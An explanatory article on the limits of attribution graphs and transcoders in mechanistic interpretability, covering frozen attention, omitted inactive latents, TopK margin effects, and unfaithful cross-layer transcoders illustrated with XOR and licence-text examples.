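An attention layer has several heads, each with its own attention pattern. If a head gives a share αₖ of its attention to token k and copies the vector vₖ from there, its output is

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

A small change earlier in the network affects this output in two ways:

Δo ≈ (α₁Δv₁ + α₂Δv₂ + …) + (Δα₁v₁ + Δα₂v₂ + …)

The first bracket is the change in what the head copies, and the second is the change in where it attends. Freezing the attention pattern sets the second bracket to zero.

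Ameisen and colleagues show the consequence with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" latents on the earlier token to the output. It therefore explains the answer only by the earlier appearance of "Sally", although "visiting" and "sad" also appeared earlier. It leaves out that "Sally" came after "Aunt", the word that also ends the prompt. Researchers call this kind of copying induction, and they had already explained it in two-layer models with older methods.

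The omission is more serious when nobody can guess the mechanism. In another example, the network is given a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the token "B" and to a latent that fires on the tokens after it, but it doesn't show how the network picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three latents that seem to fire on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these latents were crucial.

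A toy version shows how such a latent can disappear from the graph. An attention head scores each token and uses softmax to turn the scores into shares of attention, each proportional to e raised to the score. Suppose the three options would each score 0, but a "correct answer" latent adds 3 to option B's score. B then gets e³/(e³ + 2), or 91 per cent, of the head's attention, up from 33 per cent without the latent. The graph attributes the whole 91 per cent to the token "B" and draws no edge from the "correct answer" latent, unless the head also copies that latent's content. There is no error node either, because the local replacement model keeps the original attention pattern and so reproduces the head's output exactly.

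An attribution graph can also make a relevant word look irrelevant. When Haiku completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention patterns.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) reports that frozen attention made its graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts, and it uses case studies chosen because this limitation mattered less there. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published examples are therefore a poor guide to how often a graph contains the decisive step.

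Later work has mostly kept attention frozen. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes it, but describes its graphs as "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. That description fits the frozen model, where the edges add up, but not the original network, where a representation can also influence a later one by changing where a head attends. *DifFRACT*, by contrast, lists attention patterns among the things its graphs don't model, along with the text encoder that processes the prompt and all the blocks after the ones it analyses. A latent that matters only after those later blocks would therefore seem to have no effect.

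### Tracing attention to pairs of latents

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing explanation of where heads attend. In a standard attention layer, the score depends on two activations: x at the token that receives information (the query) and y at the token it may come from (the key). The score is xᵀWy, where W is a fixed matrix for each head. If SAEs write both activations as sums of latents, the score becomes

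score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢz′ⱼ · dᵢᵀWdⱼ + terms with constants and reconstruction errors

where zᵢ and z′ⱼ are latent activations at the query and the key, and the d's are decoder directions. Each term belongs to one pair of latents, so a researcher can sort the pairs by size and read the largest. With 100 active latents on each token, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens.

The researcher also has to know which heads carried a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and at each layer the information can pass through any head or skip the layer. With 12 heads per layer, five layers allow 13⁵ routes, or about 370,000. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and that linearity was the main attraction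 of transcoders. They had tried two alternatives, but these accumulated so much reconstruction error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered both halves of the induction mechanism. Earlier in the text, some heads moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally", marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt. They did so because latents for first names at the query interacted with latents for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key. At the end of the prompt, other heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle latents from the key side of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

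For the World War II question, the heads that carried "B" generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Experiments that moved the "correct answer" latents from one option to another supported this account. But the researchers could not work out in detail how those latents identified 1945, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. The method therefore moved the gap in the explanation to an earlier step, where error nodes mark it in the graph.

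The researchers' most surprising result came from two prompts, one asking the model whether a banana is yellow and the other whether it is red. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The latents on "banana" that fed the answer did not differ between the prompts in a way that explained the different answers. Instead, the information was carried by different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query-side input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph that adds all the heads together into one edge could not have shown which heads carried the information.

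However, a large term in the score doesn't always explain the attention. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a pair of latents that adds 2 to every token's score has no effect on the attention pattern. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", we also need to know why it didn't attend to the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for those tokens, but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

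Other researchers try to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. On average, the resulting graphs needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. But these graphs describe the retrained network, and the original may have used different connections. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead trains a sparse replacement for the attention layers. Combining this replacement with transcoders gave a clear graph of induction in a two-layer model, but that model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour.

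### Latents that stay inactive

Second, attribution graphs leave out inactive latents because all their outgoing edges are zero. Each edge is the source latent's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and an inactive latent has an activation of zero. Leaving out the latent also removes the edges into it, including those that kept it inactive.

Suppose a latent receives +3 from one source and −1 from a second, so it has an activation of 2. The graph shows the second source's contribution as a negative edge. If the second source contributes −4 instead, the latent doesn't fire, and the graph omits both the latent and the negative edge. The graph therefore shows suppression only when it is partial. The reconstruction error may be zero in both cases, since zero can be the correct activation for the latent.

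Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found an important case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user gives the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asks which sport he plays, it apologises and says it has no record of him. In the graph, the apology traces back to "can't answer" latents. These are activated by latents that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Latents for unfamiliar names activate the "can't answer" latents further.

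When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". An ordinary graph of that answer can show paths from Jordan and from the word "sport" to "Basketball", but not why the model answered instead of declining. To find out, the researchers included the "can't answer" latents in the graph, even though most of them were weak or inactive on this prompt. Latents for known people and known answers were suppressing them.

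The researchers knew which latents to include because they had compared two prompts that differed only in the name. In this contrastive method, they collect the latents that are active on at least one of the prompts and look for what changed them on the other. This reduces the search from 30 million latents to a manageable number, but the prompts have to differ in the right way. Comparing Michael Jordan with another famous athlete would probably not have revealed the "can't answer" latents, because they would have been suppressed on both prompts.

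Interventions mostly supported the account. Activating the "known answer" latents on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" latents was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the latents' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

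The same mechanism helps explain an error the model made. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a well-known one that he did not write. Several "known answer" latents were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" latents. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" latents strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A graph limited to active latents could show where the wrong title came from, but not why the model failed to decline.

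Searching the transcoders' fixed weights for large negative values could reveal such suppression without a second prompt, but many of these weights are interference, which means that they connect latents with no real relationship. Ameisen and colleagues point out that filtering out interference by keeping only pairs of latents that are often active together would also remove the suppressors, because a latent that reliably suppresses another is seldom active at the same time. They suggest looking instead for inactive latents that are "one ablation away" from becoming active.

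### Latents close to the cutoff

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested whether adding such latents makes a graph's predictions more accurate. Li used pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. The main pair, on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, had 32,768 latents per SAE, of which 16 could be active on a token. Li reduced or removed one active latent at the earlier layer and compared the predicted changes in the later SAE's latents with the actual changes.

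The standard graph predicts changes in the scores that TopK ranks, but holds the set of active latents fixed. Li's margin graph uses the same predicted scores but selects the top k again, so latents can enter or leave the set.

Suppose an activation is 5.0b + 4.9c, where b and c are orthogonal directions represented by latents B and C, and only one latent can be active at a time. B activates at 5.0, leaving 4.9c in the reconstruction error. If an experimenter removes an earlier latent that supplied 0.2 of b, the activation becomes 4.8b + 4.9c. C then activates at 4.9 in place of B, leaving 4.8b in the error. The standard graph wrongly predicts B at 4.8 and C inactive, while the margin graph predicts both latents correctly.

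Across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, removing one latent changed the set of active latents at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Li measured each graph's error relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. On the main pair, the median error after removing a latent was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph.

Li then tested whether the better predictions of latents also gave better predictions of the network's output. The task was subject–verb agreement, and the measure was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. For each intervention, Li put the predicted latents into the network at layer 4, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the average error in the predicted change over 4,893 interventions whose true effect was not too small to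 be useful:

| Prediction | Mean error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random latents | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact latents, old reconstruction error | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The random control added randomly selected inactive latents, as many as the margin graph added. The standard graph did better than this control, while the margin graph did worse than both the control and a prediction of no change. Adding only the margin graph's entering latents to the standard prediction gave an error of 0.247, so the latents most likely to enter raised the error more than random ones did.

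The fourth row shows why. Every latent had its true new value, but the prediction was still worse than predicting no change because the reconstruction error was out of date. In the example, the correct new latent contributes 4.9c, but the old error already contains 4.9c, so they add up to 9.8c instead of the true activation, 4.8b + 4.9c. The standard graph's latents are wrong, but adding the old error to them gives exactly the right activation. When Li supplied both the exact latents and the new reconstruction error, the prediction matched the network's true change, as it should.

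Treating errors as constants is therefore a reasonable approximation only if the set of active latents also stays fixed. When a latent turns on or off, part of the activation moves between the latents and the error. A graph that updates only the latents or only the error will count that part twice or omit it. Adding near-threshold latents to an attribution graph while leaving its error nodes fixed could thus make its predictions of the output worse.

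The problem can grow over several layers. Li also predicted changes two layers later by converting the predicted latents at the middle layer back into an activation. This conversion leaves out any change in the reconstruction error at that layer. The median prediction error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. A linear approximation that used the network's own activations throughout had an error of 0.053.

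Someone looking for suppression could also misread the switch from B to C. The earlier latent only added to b, and C was inactive because B had taken the one available place. But C became active when the experimenter removed the earlier latent, which makes it look as if that latent had been suppressing C. A search for latents that become active after one ablation would find many such cases in a TopK dictionary. This mistake is less likely with the "can't answer" latents, because they came from a JumpReLU dictionary, where each latent has its own threshold, and because interventions on them changed the model's answers.

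Li's output test covered one task and one pair of SAEs on a very small model, and none of the dictionaries were transcoders. The type of dictionary matters. Entering and leaving latents accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations in the TopK pairs, but only 5 per cent in a pair of ReLU SAEs, where latents enter and leave gradually. JumpReLU latents do jump when they cross their thresholds, but Li didn't test any.

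Predicting the changes may not be worthwhile. On a data-centre GPU, the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds for 48 interventions, while rerunning the affected part of the network took 2.9 milliseconds and gave the exact new latents and reconstruction errors.

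## Transcoders that reach the right output by a different computation

An attribution graph can have small error nodes, omit nothing important and still describe the wrong computation. This happens when the transcoders used to build it are mechanistically unfaithful, meaning that they produce the network's outputs by different steps. A transcoder for a single layer can do this by memorising common inputs. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also skip a step that the network takes. Both shortcuts reduce the number of active latents, so the training objective favours them.

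### A layer that computes absolute values

Olah's toy experiment uses a layer simple enough that its mechanism is beyond doubt. The layer receives a list of numbers, each either zero or between −1 and 1, and returns their absolute values:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Two neurons handle each number, and no number affects the output for another. A transcoder trained on this layer with a tanh penalty learned almost exactly these neurons, while one trained with an L1 penalty tended to use spare latents for duplicates.

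Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that fires on p and writes p:

contribution to y = p · ReLU(s⟨p, x⟩ − b)

With s = 1 and b = 2, for example, this latent has an activation of 1 on p and stays inactive when only one or two of the first three numbers are nonzero. The original layer has no such unit and computes the three 1s in p separately, as it would for any other input. Repeating p in 5 per cent of the data was enough for the latent to appear.

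A latent that memorises p forms only if p appears repeatedly in the data and the training loss includes a sparsity penalty. Three ordinary latents already reconstruct p exactly, so without the penalty, memorising p would not lower the loss. With the penalty, memorising p helps by replacing three active latents with one, but only if the three ordinary latents stay inactive on p. In Olah's experiment, their encoder directions had rotated so that they no longer activated on p.

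That rotation can cause errors on other inputs. Suppose the encoder direction of the latent for positive x₁ changes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, −0.6, −0.6). Its input on p is then −0.2, so it doesn't fire, and it is still correct when x₁ is the only nonzero number. But if the only nonzero number is x₂ = −0.5, the latent fires at 0.3 and adds 0.3 to y₁, which should be 0. The rotation reduces the penalty only on p and causes errors only on other inputs, so p has to be common enough for the reduction to outweigh the errors. When Olah varied the repetition and the penalty, the product of the two determined whether memorisation appeared.

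Like the general latents in absorption, the rotated latents don't activate where a more specific latent activates instead. In absorption, though, the specific latent usually represents a real feature, such as "snake", while here it reflects only a quirk of the transcoder's training data.

To measure memorisation, Olah takes a latent's contribution on p along the direction of p, subtracts its largest contribution to any one of the three outputs, and sets negative results to zero. The latent that writes (1, 1, 1) scores 3/√3 − 1, or about 0.73, while a latent that writes (1, 0, 0) scores 0. Olah calls this measure crude. It also requires knowing which input the transcoder might have memorised, so it can't find unknown cases in a real transcoder.

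### Matching the network's slopes

The faithful transcoder and the memorising one give the same output on p but respond differently to small changes around it. A layer's Jacobian lists these responses, with one entry for the slope of each output with respect to each input. For the first three numbers at p, the Jacobians are:

| | Original layer | Memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
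| Slopes of y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Slopes of y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the memorising transcoder, every output depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, squared and summed over all entries:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In the table, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. For a real MLP, computing the full Jacobian on every token would be far too expensive. But if v is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of

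‖J(MLP)v − J(transcoder)v‖²

over many choices of v equals the same penalty, and each term is cheap to compute. In the toy experiment, adding this penalty removed the memorising latent. The latents for the three numbers in p remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder could satisfy such a penalty without adopting the right mechanism. Research on adversarial attacks has a similar problem called gradient masking, in which a model's slopes become misleading. For example, a transcoder latent ReLU(100x − 99.9) has a slope of 100 at x = 1 but an activation of only 0.1, so an L1 penalty on activations adds little penalty for it. The tanh penalty helps because it is closer to a count of active latents, and Olah suggests that also penalizing each latent's share of the Jacobian might help.

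Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable if the network uses superposition. Suppose an active feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features. All ten neurons then respond to changes in their inputs, including changes that concern the other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for the active feature and nine weak ones for the rest. A good transcoder should reproduce the strong response, but the weak ones are side effects of sharing neurons. The penalty pushes the transcoder to match both, and nobody knows in advance how much mismatch to allow.

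*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses Jacobians to measure the faithfulness of existing transcoders for Gemma models. Each active latent adds the outer product of its decoder and encoder directions to the transcoder's Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most 50. The fair standard for it is therefore the best rank-50 approximation to the MLP's Jacobian. This comparison still needed a correction, because fewer than ten neurons or latents, all aligned with the normalisation weights, dominated the similarity score at many layers.

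### How the CLT penalty rewards sharing

A CLT latent can write to many layers, and the penalty makes this cheap. Ameisen and colleagues use

λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

summed over all latents in all layers, where zᵢ is a latent's activation and wᵢ is all its decoder directions joined end to end into one long vector. If a latent writes a vector of length one to each of N layers, the length of wᵢ is

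√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N

If N separate latents write the same vectors, each vector has length 1 and the lengths add up to N. For nine layers, the penalty counts a single latent as 3 and nine separate latents as 9.

The tanh further favors sharing a latent across layers, because it levels off for large values. With c = 1 and an activation of 1, one latent that writes to four layers has a penalty of tanh(2), or about 0.96, while four separate latents have a total penalty of 4 · tanh(1), or about 3.05. In a TopK design, a latent takes up one of the k places however many layers it writes to. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank the latents of all layers together by activation times the same joined length, so a latent that writes to more layers can rank higher.

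A CLT is designed to share latents across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders (PLTs) produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them with latents in layer 1. If the later layers only strengthen a property that is already there, this merging loses little and makes the graph much easier to read. It also avoids long chains, in which one missing latent can stop a researcher from tracing the path further back.

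Even in this example, the CLT may omit some of the computation. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other. The CLT graph does not show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues say the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the loop exists in the network.

Whether a CLT latent merges two layers or skips a step depends on what the later layer reads. Suppose layers 1 and 2 both add to the Copenhagen direction because each detects the word directly. Removing layer 1's addition leaves layer 2's in place, so one shared latent describes both layers well. Now suppose layer 1 computes that the city is in Denmark, and layer 2 uses that result to compute something new. Removing layer 1's result then changes what layer 2 adds. A CLT latent that reads the word and writes both results gives the right values on ordinary text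 but leaves out layer 2's dependence on layer 1.

If the later layer's output is nearly orthogonal to what it read from the earlier layer, that is one clue that it has computed something new and not just strengthened an existing property.

### A two-step circuit rewritten as a table

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and three co-authors, demonstrates skipping in a network with weights set by hand. The network computes

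(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer, layer 0, has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron that combines the results:

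i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Its value is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. All nine values have separate directions in the residual stream, so an experimenter can remove one without changing the others.

Lange's group trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer in the CLT. Both reconstructed the layer outputs perfectly. The PLT for layer 1 read only e, f, g and h, and its latents fired only when the whole expression was true, as the real neuron does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT's layer-1 latents never activated. Instead, its layer-0 latents computed the output of layer 1 directly from a, b, c and d.

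In the most closely examined CLT, only eight latents were ever active, with about two active on each input. Four corresponded to the four inputs that make the expression true, and the other four each detected a case in which one of the XORs was false. A "true" latent could also fire on a false input, but negative contributions from the other latents then cancelled its effect.

A simplified version, which I have written by hand, shows how such a table can replace two steps with one:

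i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3)

Each term equals 1 on one of the four true inputs and 0 on the other fifteen. The formula never uses e, f, g or h.

An intervention can distinguish the network from the table. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the network has e = 1, g = 1 and i = 1. Setting e to 0 between the layers makes the network compute ReLU(0 + 1 − 1), so i falls to 0. The table still gives 1 because it doesn't use e. When Lange's group cut the connection between the two layers, the network stopped working, so it depends on the intermediate values that the CLT bypasses.

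Tables grow quickly with the complexity of the computation they replace. For ten XORs joined by AND, the two-step network needs 21 neurons and the table needs 1,024 entries. The sparsity penalty does not grow with the table, because it applies to active latents and only one entry is active at a time. Dictionary size does limit the table, but a CLT needs entries only for combinations that are common in its training data. Lange's group accept that tables may be infeasible for more complicated functions, which would force a CLT to keep some of the intermediate steps.

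Any single latent is also limited in what it can compute in one step, as Ameisen and colleagues explain for addition. A latent's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it fires on both of the first two problems, it must also fire on at least one of the other two. A CLT therefore can't have a general "sum is 5" latent that reads the two numbers directly. It could still bypass such a step by using one latent for 1 + 4 and another for 2 + 3, each writing the answer, as in the XOR table.

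The toy network shows that skipping can happen, but not how often, because it has only two layers and no attention. *Sparse Transformer* uses a more realistic network, but its comparison doesn't measure how often skipping happens either. It tests only how well a dictionary recovers a layer's vectors, and a CLT could recover them well while still skipping a step between layers.

### Where the active latents are in real models

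If writing to later layers adds little sparsity penalty, a CLT should activate more latents in early layers than in late ones. Lange's group tested this on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 latents per layer, with about 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the L0 of layer 0 was often more than three times that of later layers. As a control, they trained PLTs for all layers jointly on a single summed loss. The PLTs had similar L0 across layers, so the imbalance did not come from GPT-2's activations alone.

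However, harmless merging would produce the same imbalance. If a property persists through ten layers, PLTs may need ten latents for it and a CLT only one, in the earliest layer. The GPT-2 result shows that early CLT latents account for computation that PLTs attribute to later layers, but not how much of that computation the network actually performs in later layers.

The peak at layer 0 does not appear in every model either. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with a total of 360 active latents per token. Their design lets training decide how to divide these latents among the layers. They compared it with a CLT that always has ten active latents in each layer:

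| Part of the model | Active latents, free division | Unexplained variance with ten per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 13.8 | about 5–12% in the first few layers |
| Layer 16 | 14.4, the highest | over 40% in layers 15–19 |
| Layer 36 | 0.9 | under 4% |

The number of latents in a layer mostly followed how hard that layer was to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85 between layers 5 and 27. A JumpReLU CLT also peaked in layer 16, at 28.5 latents. But the first layers received more latents than their difficulty predicted, and the last layers received fewer, even though several of them were still fairly hard to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both deviations to the small penalty for writing to later layers, as Lange's group had proposed.

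The distribution of L0 across layers is a reason to look more closely, but it can't establish that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) skips steps. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) would have helped separate the effect of letting a feature write to many layers from the effect of Qwen's activations, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't train any. They got better graph scores when training could choose how to divide active features among layers than when the division was fixed, but those scores don't test for skipped steps.

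Lange's group also compared how much each layer contributes to the output in CLT and PLT attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. They used a publicly available CLT, Gemma Scope transcoders as the PLTs, and several dozen prompts, which were memorised passages, handwritten examples or ordinary internet text. For each prompt, they added up the positive edges from each layer into the most likely output. All layers contributed about equally with the PLTs, whereas with the CLT nearly all of the contribution came from latents in layers 0 and 1.

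This is a large difference for two descriptions of the same network. Part of it may be due to the dictionaries, which different groups trained differently. As with L0, merging could also explain some of it. If a Copenhagen latent in layer 1 writes the property to every later layer, the graph will attribute all of its influence to layer 1, which may be reasonable for a property that only persists.

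### Two explanations of a licence text

The clearest disagreement comes from a passage that Gemma-2-2B has probably memorised. The MIT licence, which accompanies a lot of software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the text up to "and/or", the model predicts "sell" with almost 100 per cent probability. Lange's group wanted to know whether this prediction relies only on memorisation of the passage or also on general grammatical patterns.

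With PLTs, two important groups of latents appear in late layers. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, like "build" or "install". The verb latents receive input directly from the verbs in the list and from latents for a software or legal context. The "sell" latents depend on a larger circuit that recognises "and/or" and the licence context, and on some direct connections from words specific to the MIT licence. On this account, the model's general grammar remains active, and memorisation adds a correction that selects the right verb.

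The CLT graph also has a latent that promotes forms of "sell" and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these latents mostly connect directly to latents in layers 0 and 1, which identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the general verb latents. Someone with only the CLT graph would conclude that the model had memorised the passage and used no general grammar.

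To test whether the verb latents were general, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents fired in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. The researchers then steered two of the latents, in layers 22 and 25, with a factor of −0.7. On the MIT licence, the prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence that also contained a list of verbs, the prediction moved towards forms such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

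These results show that the latents are not specific to the MIT licence, and that the original network responds to their directions as the labels suggest. They are weaker evidence about how the network arrives at "sell". Layer 25 is the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, so anything written there affects the output almost directly. Steering along the difference between the output directions for "sell" and "selling" could change one word into the other even if the network had recalled "sell" from a table.

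A stronger test would intervene earlier in the computation. An experimenter could remove the information about verb form that the latents read at "and/or", let the later layers recompute, and see whether "sell" becomes less likely on the real licence. If memorisation alone produces the word, the removal should have little effect. This test could also show how much each of the two mechanisms contributes.

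Lange's group acknowledges that the PLTs may be wrong. Gemma might use a shallow lookup for this passage, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLTs. This could happen, for example, if several layers independently add to the same direction. A PLT latent that reads that direction in a late layer can't separate those additions from the original word, so the graph would show a chain of dependence where the network has only parallel contributions. PLTs can't skip a layer, since each must reconstruct its own layer's output, but Olah's experiment shows that a single-layer transcoder can still compute that output the wrong way.

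The abstract of the published paper calls the evidence from real models "preliminary". A reader raised a similar point about the licence, saying that the CLT might simply have missed a latent. Lange replied that this was the point, because the sparsity loss encourages such misses in the middle layers, and that the group was working on more case studies. Lange also said that the group could not yet explain why CLTs fail on memorised sequences. These should be the easiest texts for CLTs if they favour lookup tables.

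### Is faithfulness more than correct predictions?

Another reader thought the XOR example would be more convincing if it included inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong answer. The training data contained only 1 and −1, so values in between would be an easy test. This reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Lange agreed that this was a good test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would match on every input, but a description of how one model computes its answers would be false of the other.

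My handwritten XOR table supports Lange's point. It gives the same value of i as the network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including the fractions that the reader proposed. The two differ only outside that range. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network gives 1 and the table gives 0. The trained CLT is not identical to this table and might well fail on fractions, but a table can match the network on fractions without computing its intermediate step.

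Removing e exposes the table immediately, on an input from the training data. Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness in a similar way, as the degree to which the replacement and the network respond alike to perturbations. Their definition also makes the dispute smaller than it looks. An unfaithful circuit does make wrong predictions, but some of them are about changes inside the network rather than new inputs. The reader's criterion may be enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but a researcher who wants to monitor or remove an intermediate step needs to know that the network uses it.

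A third exchange was about whether one layer of latents could count as faithful, given that a single MLP layer can compute the whole function. Lange said it could not, because the real circuit has two steps and a CLT is meant to show how the network solved the task. That seems right to me, because if perfect reconstruction were enough, there would be no reason to prefer a CLT to the network's own neurons, which also reconstruct the outputs perfectly.

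### Proposed remedies

Lange's group thought the most promising remedy was to change the penalty, but they had not yet tried it. The new penalty would add up the lengths of a latent's decoder directions, rather than join the directions into one vector and measure its length. A latent that writes to N layers would then be penalized as much as N separate latents.

A commenter tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and reported little change in how L0 was spread across the layers. The decoder lengths also varied more, which made it harder to choose the setting c inside the tanh. The commenter described this as a small experiment and suggested that an additional penalty on the decoder lengths might work better.

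The tanh may be part of the reason. In the earlier example with four layers, c = 1 and an activation of 1, adding the lengths raises the penalty on a shared latent only from tanh(2) to tanh(4), or from 0.96 to just under 1.00. The penalty on four separate latents is still 3.05. The remedy works as intended only where the values inside the tanh are small. If each direction contributes 0.1, the penalty on a shared latent is 0.20 with joined lengths and 0.38 with added ones, compared with 0.40 for separate latents. Taking the tanh of each length before adding would make the penalties equal at any size, but it would also penalise the harmless merging that CLTs are designed to do.

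Another option is to limit how far a latent can write, for example to a window of five layers. A CLT for an 80-layer model would then need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training would also take much less compute. A latent could no longer write directly from the first layer to the output, but it could still skip a step within its window. Properties that persist through the whole network would need several latents.

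One could also penalise differences in L0 between layers, but a layer that computes little would then have to activate latents it doesn't need. The results for Qwen3 suggest this risk is real, since its layers differ greatly in how hard they are to reconstruct. Lange's group also suggest rewarding latents whose activations follow those of the network's own neurons. This would tie the dictionary to the network's internal steps, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so the reward could lead latents to do the same.

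Olah's Jacobian penalty might also detect skipped steps if applied to each layer of a CLT. On the inputs that make the XOR expression true, the real layer-1 neuron has a slope of 1 with respect to each of e, f, g and h. The CLT has no active latent in that layer, so its slopes are all 0 and the penalty is 4. But if a later layer strengthens the Copenhagen direction by reading it from the stream, a merged latent would also have the wrong slopes. The penalty would need to allow for that. Olah's experiment had only one layer, so it did not test this case.

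To check a particular graph, Lange's group recommend interrupting what one layer passes to the next in the original network. In the Copenhagen example, a researcher could remove the Denmark direction after it first appears and let the later MLPs recompute their outputs. If the later Copenhagen activity also falls, the network uses the loop that the CLT graph omits. The test requires this recomputation. Constrained patching, the intervention method that Ameisen and colleagues mainly use, holds MLP outputs fixed within the edited layers, so it would hide the response of any step in that range.

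## Running the replacement model alone and comparing other decompositions

The output of a local replacement model always matches the network's because researchers add the reconstruction errors back. A stricter test leaves the errors out, so the output depends on the transcoders alone. Researchers can also compare transcoders with other decompositions, which use the network's neurons or pieces of its weight matrices as units.

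### Reconstruction and replacement

Reconstruction still means how well each transcoder fits its own layer, and replacement means how closely the whole replacement model's predictions match the network's.

Ameisen and colleagues measure how well the replacement model substitutes for the original network by running it from the first layer to the last without correcting its errors. During training, their CLTs read only activations from the original network, but in the replacement model, each layer after the first reads a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier layers. These errors can also change attention patterns, which they cannot do in the local replacement model.

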